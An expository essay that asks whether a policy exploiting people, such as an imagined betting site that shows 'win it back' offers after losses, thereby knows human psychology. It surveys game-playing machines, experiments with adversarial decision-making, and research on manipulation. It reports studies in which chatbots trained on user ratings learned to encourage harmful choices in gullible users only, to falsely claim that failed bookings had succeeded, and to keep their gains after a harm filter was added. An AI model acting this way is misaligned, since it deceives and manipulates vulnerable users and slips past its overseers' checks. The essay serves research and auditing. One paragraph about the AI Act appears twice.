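# Can a policy's exploitative behavior alone show that it knows human psychology?

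## What it would mean for a policy to know people

In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule that maps what a system has observed to the action it takes next. Engineers often produce one by reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a numerical reward after each action and a training procedure adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more frequent. If the reward depends on how people respond, the policy may exploit habits and weaknesses that nobody described to it, without ever outputting a prediction about anyone. Philosophers of mind and AI safety researchers disagree about whether such a policy knows something about human psychology, and they disagree most when an observer can see only its behavior.

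A *human tendency* is a regularity in how people choose or react, such as betting more after a loss. A policy *exploits* a tendency when it gains more, by its own measure of success, than it would from people without the tendency. The idea is old in computer game-playing. Early chess programs planned by the minimax principle, which assumes an opponent who never errs. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) recounts how researchers then recognized that real players have cognitive biases and limited time to compute, and that a program with knowledge of those limits could do better than minimax.

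### A betting site with two offers

Suppose a betting site uses a policy to pick one of two offers whenever a customer returns. Offer A carries the slogan "win it back", and offer B is an ordinary bonus. The policy's only input is the customer's recent results, say whether they won or lost each of their last three bets. Its reward is the money the customer then stakes. It outputs only offers, with no customer profile, forecast or text of its own.

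Suppose the policy starts training by choosing offers at random. After a run of losses, customers stake an average of $30 if they see A and $20 if they see B. After a run of wins, they stake $15 if they see A and $20 if they see B. Training pushes the policy toward showing A to customers on a losing run and B to everyone else. If customers had staked $20 regardless of their recent results and the slogan, no choice of offers could have raised the takings, so the extra $10 from each losing customer comes from a human tendency. No engineer wrote "people who have just lost will chase their losses" into the system, and no part of it outputs that sentence.

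This case is close to current practice. The Australian Communications and Media Authority's *AI and interactive gambling* (2026) lists personalised promotions among licensed gambling providers' uses of AI. Chambers and Partners' *AI in the iGaming Industry* warns that an algorithm that increases offers to players who show signs of financial distress or compulsive behavior may fall under the European Union AI Act's ban on manipulative practices.

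### Explicit and implicit models of people

Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes some portion of the observed interaction history and predicts the agent's next action, goal, or class of behavior. A system that contains such a function for people has an *explicit human model*. The betting policy is also a function of the history, but it returns an offer.

A recommender system from September 2026 is an example of the explicit kind. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter network to predict how a particular user would respond to a particular item, given that user's history. The network's predicted rewards correlated with users' actual ratings at r = 0.70. These predictions then served as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter network to choose items. The predictor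 is a separate component that an auditor could query about any user. Anything the smaller network learned about users from the predictor is stored, if anywhere, in the smaller network's own parameters, as with the betting policy.

Engineers call this second arrangement implicit modeling. Albrecht and Stone give the example of a program that has a set of ready-made strategies, each the best reply to some kind of opponent, and learns which to follow. The strategies reflect how opponents behave, though the program never predicts a move. This method has worked in variants of poker. The agent in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise maximizes its expected reward without having to identify its opponent's strategy.

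A policy that models opponents implicitly can still adapt to them, though some methods produce only a fixed habit. In the multi-agent systems that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) classes as implicit, the trained agents have no explicit mechanism for adapting to opponents they never met in training. But the poker-style player in *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) exploits different opponents without changing its parameters, because it reads the record of play so far. How many opponents it can handle depends largely on how long a record it can read. The betting policy reads three results, which makes eight possible records, so it can sort customers into at most eight groups.

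Albrecht and Stone point out that explicit models are easier to inspect, and *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* suggests adding one to its system partly to find out how the system works internally. The term "implicit model" should not settle for a judge whether a policy contains a model, though, because the term assumes there is one. Engineers use it for methods that do well against opponents without predicting them.

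### The proposal to do without human models

The question became practical in AI safety because of a proposal to avoid human models. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) asked researchers to put more effort into designing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, that works without modeling people.

Their definition of a human model is deliberately rough. It covers any model that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, approval or observed behavior, or from the processes that generate those expressions. It also covers models that predict or imitate other parts of human thought and behavior. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to evaluate things, which include approving whatever looks good at the time. Human models capture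 the procedures. Their example is a machine-learning model that accurately predicts people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models is that they make *independent audits* less informative. Suppose an AGI designs a mass transit system for a new city and human experts check the design. If the AGI has no model of people, a design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design. If it does have one, the design may look good because the AGI knows what experts approve. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so that a higher score reveals less about what the student understands. They concede that avoiding human models only weakens the effect, because engineers who keep rejecting and repairing designs that look bad also select for designs that fool them. But this outside selection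 is slow, whereas a system that models its auditors can do the selecting itself, far more often.

This argument does not require the model to be a separate component. A design tool that had absorbed what pleases inspectors, without ever computing a prediction about one, would spoil the audit just as thoroughly. Much of their second reason, *bugs*, does not require a separate model either. A faulty system does more damage when its behavior depends on information about people. If an error flips the sign of its objective, it is better for that objective to be about puzzles than about human preferences. A system that encodes human values correctly can also be threatened by others who want to control it. And a system with a good psychological model can work out which mistakes its overseers will make, so human modeling, they write, lies "very close to human manipulation" in the space of possible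 designs.

Their other two reasons require a richer model of people. *Mind crime* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of morally relevant beings inside a computation, and a detailed enough simulation of a person might be such a being. *Unexpected agents* are parts of a system that come to pursue their own goals. This danger grows, slightly in their estimate, when the system has to predict creatures that pursue goals. A rule that maps eight records of wins and losses to two offers poses neither risk. So how much of a "human model" a system must have before it is a concern depends on which risk is at issue. Information about people in almost any form is enough to raise the concerns about audits and manipulation, while mind crime and unexpected agents become risks only with something like a simulated person.

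Kumar and Garrabrant saw that implicit human models complicate their proposal to avoid modeling humans. A transit system is for people, so its specification contains facts about them. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. If every such trace counts as a human model, hardly any useful system is free of them, and the proposal cannot be followed. Otherwise, someone has to define how much information about people counts as a model of them.

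### Modeling by degrees

In February 2021 Garrabrant discussed the proposal with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who doubted that it was promising. Shah suggested replacing the yes-or-no question with a scale from 0 to 10, and argued that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on the task its builders set and much less on whether humans supply the training feedback. Shah illustrated this with figures he acknowledged were invented. If people graded a physics system's reasoning as well as its results, the human information it takes in might increase tenfold. For a sales or marketing system, the same change might add 1 percent, because the task already involves people so heavily.

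Choosing betting offers is marketing, so the policy belongs high on Shah's scale if we judge it by its task, but near the bottom if we judge it by the size of its rule. Anyone who uses the policy's behavior to judge whether it knows human psychology has to account for this mismatch.

Garrabrant brought in a quantity from information theory. The *mutual information* between two things measures, in bits, how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

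I(T; P) = H(T) − H(T | P)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about T, and H(T | P) is the uncertainty that remains after learning P. In the betting site example, let T be the town where the site operates, with even odds between a town where losers chase their losses and one where they do not, and let P be the policy that training produces. Before seeing the policy, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about the town. If training always yields "A after losses" in the first town and never in the second, the policy reveals the town and the mutual information is one bit. If the policy matches the town only nine times in ten, the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits.

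By this measure the policy carries information about people. But it would carry just as much if the two towns spoke different languages and the policy merely printed its offers in the right one, which would show no insight into gamblers. A participant in the discussion argued that mutual information sets too low a bar, and suggested counting only the information that remains after accounting for physics and other background facts. Garrabrant agreed that mutual information should not be the test of whether a system models humans. It is intractable to compute for real systems, and it is undefined until someone chooses a probability distribution over the alternatives, such as the even odds on the two towns above. Garrabrant hoped for a successor, "logical mutual information", that nobody had yet worked out.

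Garrabrant wanted such a measure to help with oversight. Garrabrant thought that, with enough work, an overseer might learn to tell whether a system is reasoning about physics or about people. Telling harmless from manipulative reasoning about people looked much harder, so Garrabrant thought the restriction should cover both. Shah was more hopeful about oversight and saw less need for the restriction. Either way, the plan relies on looking inside the system, which an observer limited to behavior cannot do.

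### Three things "knows" can mean

A system can carry information without knowing anything, as a tree's rings carry information about past rainfall. Philosophers usually hold that knowledge requires at least a true, well-supported belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes several rival accounts of belief, and "the policy knows that losers chase" has a different meaning under each of three of them.

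Knowing people can mean having a **reliable ability**. On dispositional accounts, believing something means being disposed to act as though it were true, across actual and possible circumstances. This is a low threshold, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, observe that on some of these accounts a simple reinforcement learning agent has beliefs if it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goals. The betting policy does this with every offer. The standard objection is that behavior depends on both beliefs and desires, so the same actions fit many combinations of the two. Using slogan A after losses fits a system that wants larger stakes and believes losers chase their losses, but it would equally fit a system that wants to cheer up losers and believes the slogan consoles them. The policy was trained with money staked as its reward, which favors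 the first reading, but someone who observed only its behavior would not know this.

It can mean that a **good interpretation** of the policy assigns it this belief. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For Dennett, to have beliefs is to behave in ways that this strategy captures simply and fairly accurately when physical or engineering descriptions make prediction hard. The betting policy is a borderline case, because the rule "A after losses, otherwise B" already describes its behavior simply. Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, also requires that the behavior make sense as language, and a system that emits only two offers gives an interpreter almost no evidence.

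Or it can mean that a **structure inside the system** represents the fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of mind accept the core of this view, representationalism. On Fred Dretske's version, a system represents a condition if some part of it has the function of entering a certain state only when that condition holds. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them toward deep, oxygen-poor water. Dretske would say the magnets represent the direction of that water, but he would not credit the bacteria with beliefs in the full sense, which require many such systems working together and learning by association. The betting policy has a state that tracks whether the customer has been losing, but its offers alone don't show whether any part of it tracks the customer's *urge to recover the money*.

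A thought experiment in the encyclopedia shows how much accounts of belief can disagree. An alien named Rudolfo comes to Earth by spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every way like a neighbor. Many people would say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, without knowing what is in Rudolfo's head. A strict representationalist would want to look there first. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges that no theory of belief is universally accepted, then adopts a working definition for AI systems. Judging by the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers trying to build theory of mind (the ability to understand others through their beliefs and desires) into AI also don't agree on what would count as success.

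### Exploiting is not yet manipulating

The claim that the betting site's policy manipulates its customers goes further than the claim that it exploits them, and on some accounts it presupposes that the policy knows their psychology. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Incentive is easy to establish here, since the reward rises when losing customers stake more. Covertness depends on what customers understand about the offers, and harm depends on what happens to their savings. An investigator can study both without a theory of the policy's mind.

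Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behavior if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects some objective, but they acknowledge that there is no consensus on what such an understanding requires. They also report a more exact definition by Henry Ashton, a coauthor, in which a system intends a result when it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The policy could have shown B, and larger stakes raise its reward. At least in training, it could also observe the stakes, since they fed back into the rule. The remaining condition is foresight, and asking whether the policy foresees that a losing customer will stake more is the same as asking whether it knows that losers chase.

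Lawyers can get around this difficulty by imputing an intention from outside. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention and foreseeable effects as possible sources.

 

Lawyers can attribute an intention to a system based on facts outside it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention and foreseeable effects as possible grounds. Philosophers can also drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* defines manipulated behavior as behavior that an injustice explains, so technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions. Few philosophers have dropped the requirement, according to Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, because a definition without intention may count too much as manipulation.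 A judge can therefore find that the betting policy exploits its customers without deciding whether it manipulates them.

### Where a judge should start

Before asking whether a policy knows human psychology, a judge has to establish that it gains by exploiting a psychological tendency. If customers who are losing would stake more whichever slogan they saw, the policy's preference for slogan A would be an accident of training, and there would be no exploit for knowledge to explain. Once the gain is shown to be real and to depend on the tendency, the judge has to choose a criterion for knowledge, because the same offers can pass a test of ability yet provide little evidence that the policy represents the tendency, which a representationalist requires.

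If the criterion is behavioral, the judge must then check that the ascription "It knows that losers chase" predicts what the policy will do with new customers or records better than a plain list of its past offers does. Critics object that, on a loose enough standard, everything that deals with people would count as modeling them. The judge can ask what the policy knows once the ascription has passed this predictive check. It may be something about minds (losers hope to get their money back), something about habits (people bet more after a loss), or only a response rate (after three losses, offer A brings in $30 and offer B $20).

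## Showing that a policy exploits a human tendency

To show that a policy exploits a human tendency, an investigator has to measure a gain and trace it to the tendency. This takes four steps:

1. Fix what counts as a gain for the policy, such as rounds won or money staked.
2. Find the baseline, meaning what the policy would gain from people without the tendency. Anything above the baseline is the surplus.
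3. Remove the tendency, leave everything else alone, and check that the surplus vanishes.
4. Change the person, and check whether the policy's action changes too.

A policy can exploit a tendency even if it always takes the same action, because that action may work on most people. Testing the policy with different people shows whether it adjusts to individuals or only repeats an action that works on most of them.

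### The test in matching pennies

Matching pennies is the simplest setting for this test. Two players secretly pick heads or tails and then reveal their picks. One player wins a coin if the picks match, and the other wins it if they differ. Someone who picks by tossing a fair coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, so the baseline for a policy's average gain is exactly zero.

Suppose that Ann repeats her last choice 60% of the time. A policy that always bets on repetition wins 60% of rounds against her. It earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 coins per round, or about 200 coins over 1,000 rounds. Luck can also produce a surplus, so the investigator compares the result with the standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in the win rate:

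√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. The policy's 60% win rate is about six standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, and luck almost never produces a gap that large. Over only 100 rounds, the standard error would be 5 points, and the same win rate would be two standard errors above chance.

An investigator can remove the tendency by asking Ann to flip a coin and play whatever it shows. She still faces the same policy, but its win rate should fall to 50%. In *Mind Reader*, Satat ran a version of this check on a program that combined 26 simple predictors of a player's next key press, replacing the person with a computer's random choices. In a single game to 500 points, the program guessed wrong about half the time, as the theory predicts, and none of the 26 predictors did better than the others. The game lasted 997 of a possible 999 rounds.

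People's choices can be partly predictable even when they try to be random, which gives a policy something to exploit. *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models* (Bocharov, Freedman and colleagues, 2020) used strings of 1,000 zeros and ones from volunteers asked to be as random as possible, along with over a hundred sequences from people playing against a computer. Given a stretch of a person's sequence, the programs predicted the next few choices correctly about 64% of the time. For a handful of people, though, no program did better than chance. A surplus averaged over a population may therefore come from most of its members rather than all of them.

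The strength of a tendency may also depend on the setting. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018) cites psychological research in which people playing competitive games like matching pennies produced sequences with fewer identifiable biases. Bocharov and colleagues found little difference between the sequences from their game and those people typed alone. Since the evidence conflicts, an investigator should measure the tendency in the setting where the policy operates.

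Ben, unlike Ann, repeats his last choice only 40% of the time. The policy that always bets on repetition wins 40% of rounds against him, so it loses as much to Ben as it wins from Ann. In a population made up equally of Anns and Bens, it gains nothing on average, although everyone has a tendency. To gain from both, a policy has to keep some record of how each person plays. A zero surplus therefore shows that this policy does not exploit these people, but not that they have no tendency. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) point out in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* that recognizing when an opponent's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard.

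### Shannon's and Hagelbarger's machines

In the 1950s two researchers at Bell Laboratories built machines that kept such a record. Claude Shannon described one in a 1953 memo titled "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine". The memo, which Boing Boing quotes, lists eight situations based on whether the player won or lost the round before last, whether they then kept or changed their choice, and whether they won or lost the last round. In each situation the player can either repeat their last choice or change it.

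For each of eight situations, the machine stored what the player had done the last two times it came up, which took 16 bits in total. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine played as if the player would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random. For example, suppose a player loses with heads, changes to tails and wins. If the player stuck with the winning choice the last two times this happened, the machine guesses tails.

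David Hagelbarger's 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, presents his machine as a step toward computers that adjust to a changing environment, which the telephone industry might want because its customers' needs keep changing. According to *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020), SEER distinguished eight situations based on its own wins and moves. Each situation had a counter that went up when repeating SEER's last choice would have won and down when changing it would have won. The counter could not go past +3 or −3, so old rounds soon stopped mattering.

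SEER also stored how many of its last two rounds it had won in each situation. After two wins it always followed the counter, and after one win it did so 75% of the time. After two losses it chose at random, which limited its losses to a player who had worked out its pattern.

SEER won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%, according to *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019). This is about six and a half standard errors above one half, so the evidence that SEER had a surplus is as strong as in the example of Ann, though the surplus is only a third as large.

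Shannon's machine followed a simplified version of SEER's strategy with about half as many relays, the electrical switches that served as memory. An umpire machine connected the two for several thousand games, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both in software and had them play ten matches of 200 rounds. Shannon's design won all ten, by an average of 112.8 rounds to 87.2. These scores show that Shannon's machine could exploit regularities in SEER, but they are not evidence that it exploited a human tendency, since neither player was human.

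Tian and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on people. Their program models players as reasoning a limited number of steps about their opponent ("he'll repeat his choice, so I'll match it") and changing that number after wins and losses. It estimates each player's pattern from the rounds so far. Thirty volunteers played 150 rounds against this program and 150 against one that chose at random. The order of the two programs was randomized, and the volunteers didn't know that they differed. The learning program beat 27 of the 30, while the random program's score stayed close to zero. If each match were a coin toss, the probability of 27 or more wins would be about four in a million.

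The random opponent in this experiment rules out the explanation that people do badly against any opponent, for example because the screen confuses them. It would not reveal a bug that let the learned strategy see a volunteer's choice before making its own, because a random strategy would ignore the leaked choice. Having some volunteers choose by flipping a coin would reveal such a bug, because the learned strategy would still win.

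### When an action is not a prediction

In matching pennies, choosing a move is equivalent to predicting the opponent's move. A player who wins by matching should show heads exactly when the opponent is more likely to show heads. An observer can therefore treat each move as a prediction and check whether it was right.

SEER's counters recorded only which of its own moves would have won, but each count can be translated into whether the player stays or switches, which Shannon's machine stored directly. Suppose SEER and the player both showed heads in the last round. Repeating heads wins the next round only if the player also repeats heads. If instead SEER showed heads and the player showed tails, repeating heads wins only if the player switches.

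The betting site's offers do not translate into predictions about the customer in this way. When the policy shows a losing customer the slogan "win it back" (offer A), we can infer at most that A brings in more than the ordinary bonus (offer B), not how much the customer will stake or why. The customer is not choosing between A and B, so nothing they do next makes the offer right or wrong. A $25 stake after A neither confirms nor refutes anything until the investigator knows what the customer would have staked after B.

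The baseline is also harder to find. Suppose half of the returning customers are on a losing run. With the stakes assumed earlier, the policy takes an average of $30 from each of them and $20 from each of the others, or $25 per customer overall. It would take $20 from customers who stake $20 whatever happens, so the surplus is $5 per customer. But an investigator has to measure the $20 baseline, because the rules of the game aren't enough to calculate it.

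One way to test whether a policy exploits a human tendency is to randomly show losing customers either slogan A or slogan B, with identical terms. If individual stakes have a standard deviation of $40 and each group has 400 customers, the standard error of the difference in average stakes is about $2.80, so a $10 gap would be about 3.5 standard errors.

The investigator cannot remove a gambler's urge to chase losses, but can run the same comparison on customers who have just won to see whether the slogan raises their stakes too. In the example, it raises stakes by $10 after losses and lowers them by $5 after wins. A slogan that was merely better advertising would have raised stakes in both cases. The comparison should follow the same customers through wins and losses, because people on losing runs may be a different kind of gambler from the start.

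The policy's action depends only on the customer's last three results. Two customers who have just lost three bets get the same offer, even if one of them never chases losses. The policy has therefore adjusted to a situation that makes people susceptible, but it doesn't distinguish susceptible people from others.

### An adversary tested on real people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained policies to steer people's choices. Learning directly from people would have taken too many trials, so they first trained a small neural network, the *learner model*, on records of people performing a task, to predict their next choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train an *adversary* to steer the learner model. New volunteers recruited online then performed the task against the adversary.

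In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, sometimes earning a small reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, and it aimed to make people prefer one of them, the target. Because both squares had the same number of rewards, a person with no exploitable habit of learning from rewards would have no reason to prefer either, so the baseline is choosing the target 50% of the time.

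The 157 volunteers chose the target 70% of the time. In simulations, the adversary wasted the other square's rewards by placing them there when the player was unlikely to choose it. Against a simulated player who tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try of the other square, it placed a reward on the other square just after each such try, when the player was likely to miss it.

Dezfouli and colleagues also built an adversary to steer Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each choice is worth and has different tendencies from humans. The table shows how often each adversary got each simulated player to choose the target.

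| Adversary trained against | Played against the model of people | Played against Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| The model of people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.4% |

The first adversary lost about four fifths of its margin above 50% when it was used against Q-learning instead of the model of people. Its gains therefore depended on how people learn, not on a feature of the task that would push any learner toward the target. The rest may come from tendencies that people and Q-learning share.

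A second task tested how well people hold back a response. Volunteers saw 350 symbols and had to press the space bar for nine in ten and refrain for the rest. The adversary could choose only when the rare symbols appeared. Volunteers averaged 11.7 errors against it and 9.5 when the rare symbols came at random. The adversary put more of the rare symbols toward the end, where people in the original data had made more mistakes. It exploited a human tendency with the same fixed policy for everyone, since it received no information about the individual.

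In the third task, the volunteer was an investor who received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could give any part of them to the adversary. The experimenter tripled the amount given, and the adversary chose how much to return. One adversary, trained to maximize its own earnings, made large repayments at first, cut them sharply once people were investing, and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, left a smaller gap between them than random repayments did, so exploiting a tendency in this sense need not hurt the person who has it.

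These experiments, which had a baseline and hundreds of participants, show that a policy can exploit real people. They provide less evidence on whether a policy can do this without an explicit human model, because the system used one in the choice and investment tasks. During the test, the learner model tracked the volunteer's actions and passed its internal state and its predicted probabilities for the next choice to the adversary.

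The adversary in the space-bar task is closer to the betting policy. It had learned from a predictive model. During the test, its only inputs were the trial number and how many symbols of each kind it had already shown, so anything it had learned about people's lapses of attention was in its own parameters. The predictive model did not have to be large either. The recurrent part of the learner model for this task had eight units, according to the *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

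### Language models that target susceptible users

The adversary in the square-choosing task adjusted to what each person did. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a language model can learn to pick out susceptible users from the way they present themselves. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot already trained to avoid harmful answers, and had it talk with simulated users played by other language models. These users rated its replies, and the researchers trained it to give well-rated replies more often.

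In one setting, a user tells the chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use or theft. When every simulated user rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, it learned to do so within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning willing to reward harmful replies. The trained chatbot encouraged those users to give in and still gave the rest appropriate advice.

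This experiment fits the test unusually well because the experimenters created the tendency and could remove it. Gameable users differed from others only in how they gave feedback and in their background descriptions, which hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues illustrated the effect with two openings that were identical except for the user's character traits, and the same chatbot treated the two users differently. The effect appeared even when the model was not told outright that a user was gullible. It also appeared in another model family, Gemma-2, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

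Training gave the chatbot an incentive to treat users differently, since harmful replies to everyone would have lost it the approval of the other 98%. This selectivity also makes the exploit hard to find from outside. An investigator who samples 100 users at random has a 13% chance of meeting no gameable user. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language on a chatbot trained with 2% gameable users, and it scored no differently from the original model. An investigator with only behavioral evidence needs to examine the users from whom the policy gains the most, since averages can hide them.

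A policy can also change its method and still get the same gain. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the experimenters used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lies stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking. Someone testing only for lying would have concluded that the problem was solved. It is better to track the user's approval, the gain specified at the start.

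Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Williams and colleagues warn that such text may not reflect how the model produced the reply, so an observer cannot treat it as a report of what the model relied on.

The study's gameable users are language models whose instructions make them reward bad advice, and the chatbot learned the cues that came with those instructions. The study does not show whether real people who write the same way would give the same ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their simulated feedback is unrepresentative, but argue that a small minority of such users would be enough.

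They also cite a user study by Wen and colleagues (2024), which found that training on human ratings can lead models to mislead paid raters about factual and coding questions. The study is evidence of the gain with real people, but it doesn't test targeting, because a model in ordinary training usually has no information about the person rating it.

### Gains that are not exploits

When an investigator tests many policies and reports the best one, luck produces more apparent exploits than the standard error suggests. If a company tries 40 policies that play no better than chance for 100 rounds each of matching pennies, it should expect about one of them to win 60 rounds or more. Running the winning policy again on fresh rounds is an easy safeguard.

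The standard error also assumes that the observations are independent. In *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior*, Poundstone describes a 1937 American radio series that invited listeners to receive telepathic messages, such as a sequence of blacks and whites picked by a roulette wheel. Listeners sent in over a million guesses, and the sponsor's foundation put the odds against coincidence at ten million million million to one. Louis Goodfellow, a psychologist who worked on the series, traced the result to habits that listeners shared. People all over the country favored the same sequences, and ten of the fifteen transmitted sequences happened to be popular ones. In a follow-up survey, 78% of people chose heads first. Because of these shared habits, the million guesses amounted to something like fifteen independent trials.

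The same thing can happen at the betting site. If one football result puts thousands of customers on a losing run on the same evening, their stakes depend on that evening's events as well as on the slogan, so the investigator needs data from many evenings more than from many customers.

**A gain above chance can come from something other than human psychology.** The radio series' sponsor distributed cards so thin that people could see through them, and the psychologist B. F. Skinner "guessed" 23 out of 25 in front of his students. He would have averaged five by luck, but the surplus had nothing to do with anybody's psychology. The robot in Schneier on Security's *Rock-Paper-Scissors Robot* (2019) is a similar case. One reader commented that it merely uses its speed to follow a decision the person made hundreds of milliseconds earlier. An investigator could test this by having the player choose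 by rolling a die, and the robot would win just as often because it does not depend on any human habit of choice.

Simulated people can have weaknesses that real people lack. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary got a model of people to choose the target 76.4% of the time, but got volunteers to choose it only 70% of the time. They suggest that the volunteers may have differed from the people whose data trained the model. They also warn that an adversary may push a model into situations its training data never covered, where its predictions are poor. Williams and colleagues had no real users to compare with their simulated ones.

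Newer systems have the same difficulty. The recommender from September 2026 was trained on rewards from a model that predicted users' ratings. The predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the actual ratings, which leaves about half of the variation in ratings unexplained. A policy trained this way may gain from the predictor's errors as easily as from the users' habits, and only a trial with the users themselves can distinguish the two.

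## Judging by ability: behaviorist criteria and the lookup table

A judge who has shown that the betting policy exploits its customers, but cannot see inside it, may well start with a *behaviorist criterion* for knowledge, a test based only on what a system does and would do. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic account of knowledge in these terms in *The Concept of Mind* (1949).

### Ryle on knowing how

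Ryle separated knowing *that* something is the case from knowing *how* to do something, such as play chess or tell jokes. He argued that people can act intelligently without first considering a rule and then following it, as many philosophers had assumed they must. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. A chess player, for example, has to think of the one maxim that fits the position out of thousands that don't. If every intelligent act needed an intelligent act of consideration before it, nobody could begin to act.

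People can know how to do things they can't put into words. Ryle imagines a boy who learns chess by watching games and noticing which of his moves other players accept. Though he has never heard the rules, he knows how to play if he normally makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when an opponent makes one. By this standard, the betting policy's inability to describe gamblers isn't evidence that it lacks knowledge of them.

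But good results aren't enough. A clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks perfectly, yet we credit the intelligence to the people responsible for them. For Ryle, know-how depends on what the performer *would* do in other conditions. It is a disposition, like brittleness. Glass is brittle if it would shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. But brittleness, reflexes and habits are "single-track" dispositions, with one kind of trigger and much the same response each time, whereas know-how can show itself in an unlimited variety of ways.

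Suppose a soldier hits the bull's-eye. To find out whether the shot was luck, Ryle would watch what else the soldier does. A marksman can hit the target again when the wind strengthens or the range changes, gets closer after a miss, and can advise a neighboring soldier. No single sign settles the matter, but a few different ones usually do. Spectators put a drunk's one brilliant chess move down to luck if most of the drunk's other moves break the rules and the drunk wouldn't repeat the move in the same position.

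Ryle adds that skill differs from mere habit because the performer is still learning, so each performance changes the next instead of copying the last.

### Testing the betting policy in new conditions

Suppose the site's engineers stopped training the policy at launch. Anyone could then write out its whole behavior in eight lines, one for each possible record. Daniel Dennett notes in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* that one can spell out a bank's dispositions toward a depositor in full, but that Ryle knew better than to define vanity or wit as a list of inputs and outputs. The betting policy is like the bank. The table compares the policy with someone who knows how to exploit people who chase their losses.

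| Change in conditions | The betting policy | A skilled exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator bans the words "win it back" | Has no other appeal to losers | Finds another phrase with the same appeal |
| One customer has ignored offer A after ten losing runs | Shows A again | Tries something else on that customer |
| Customers tire of A, and after losses it now brings in less than B | Keeps showing A | Switches to B |
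| A customer has just lost heavily on a rival site | Cannot react, because it reads only its own site's results | Picks up hints from how the customer bets |
| The owners now want losing customers to stop betting | Keeps showing A | Drops A and suggests a break |

The policy fails in every row, so by Ryle's standard it has a habit rather than a skill. Its offers did change during training as the stakes came in, and Ryle treats such learning as the mark of a skill, but the learning may belong to the training procedure that selected the policy.

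Hagelbarger's SEER did better on one point, because it corrected its mistakes as it played, though only in one game against one opponent at a time. A policy can therefore have the readiness to correct itself that Ryle requires but not the range, so a judge should test for both.

The judge should also choose new conditions in which the old habit of showing A after losses is unprofitable, because only those can distinguish the habit from skill. If the habit happens to be profitable in six out of ten new conditions, it scores six without any skill. With ten conditions in which it is unprofitable, and two possible offers in each, the habit scores zero, and a policy that guesses has about a 1% chance (11 in 1,024) of getting nine or more right.

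### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Most philosophers accepted Ryle's separation of knowing how from knowing that until Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued in *Knowing How* that the first is a kind of the second. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. She must also grasp this under what they call a practical mode of presentation, according to the definition quoted in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak 2008).

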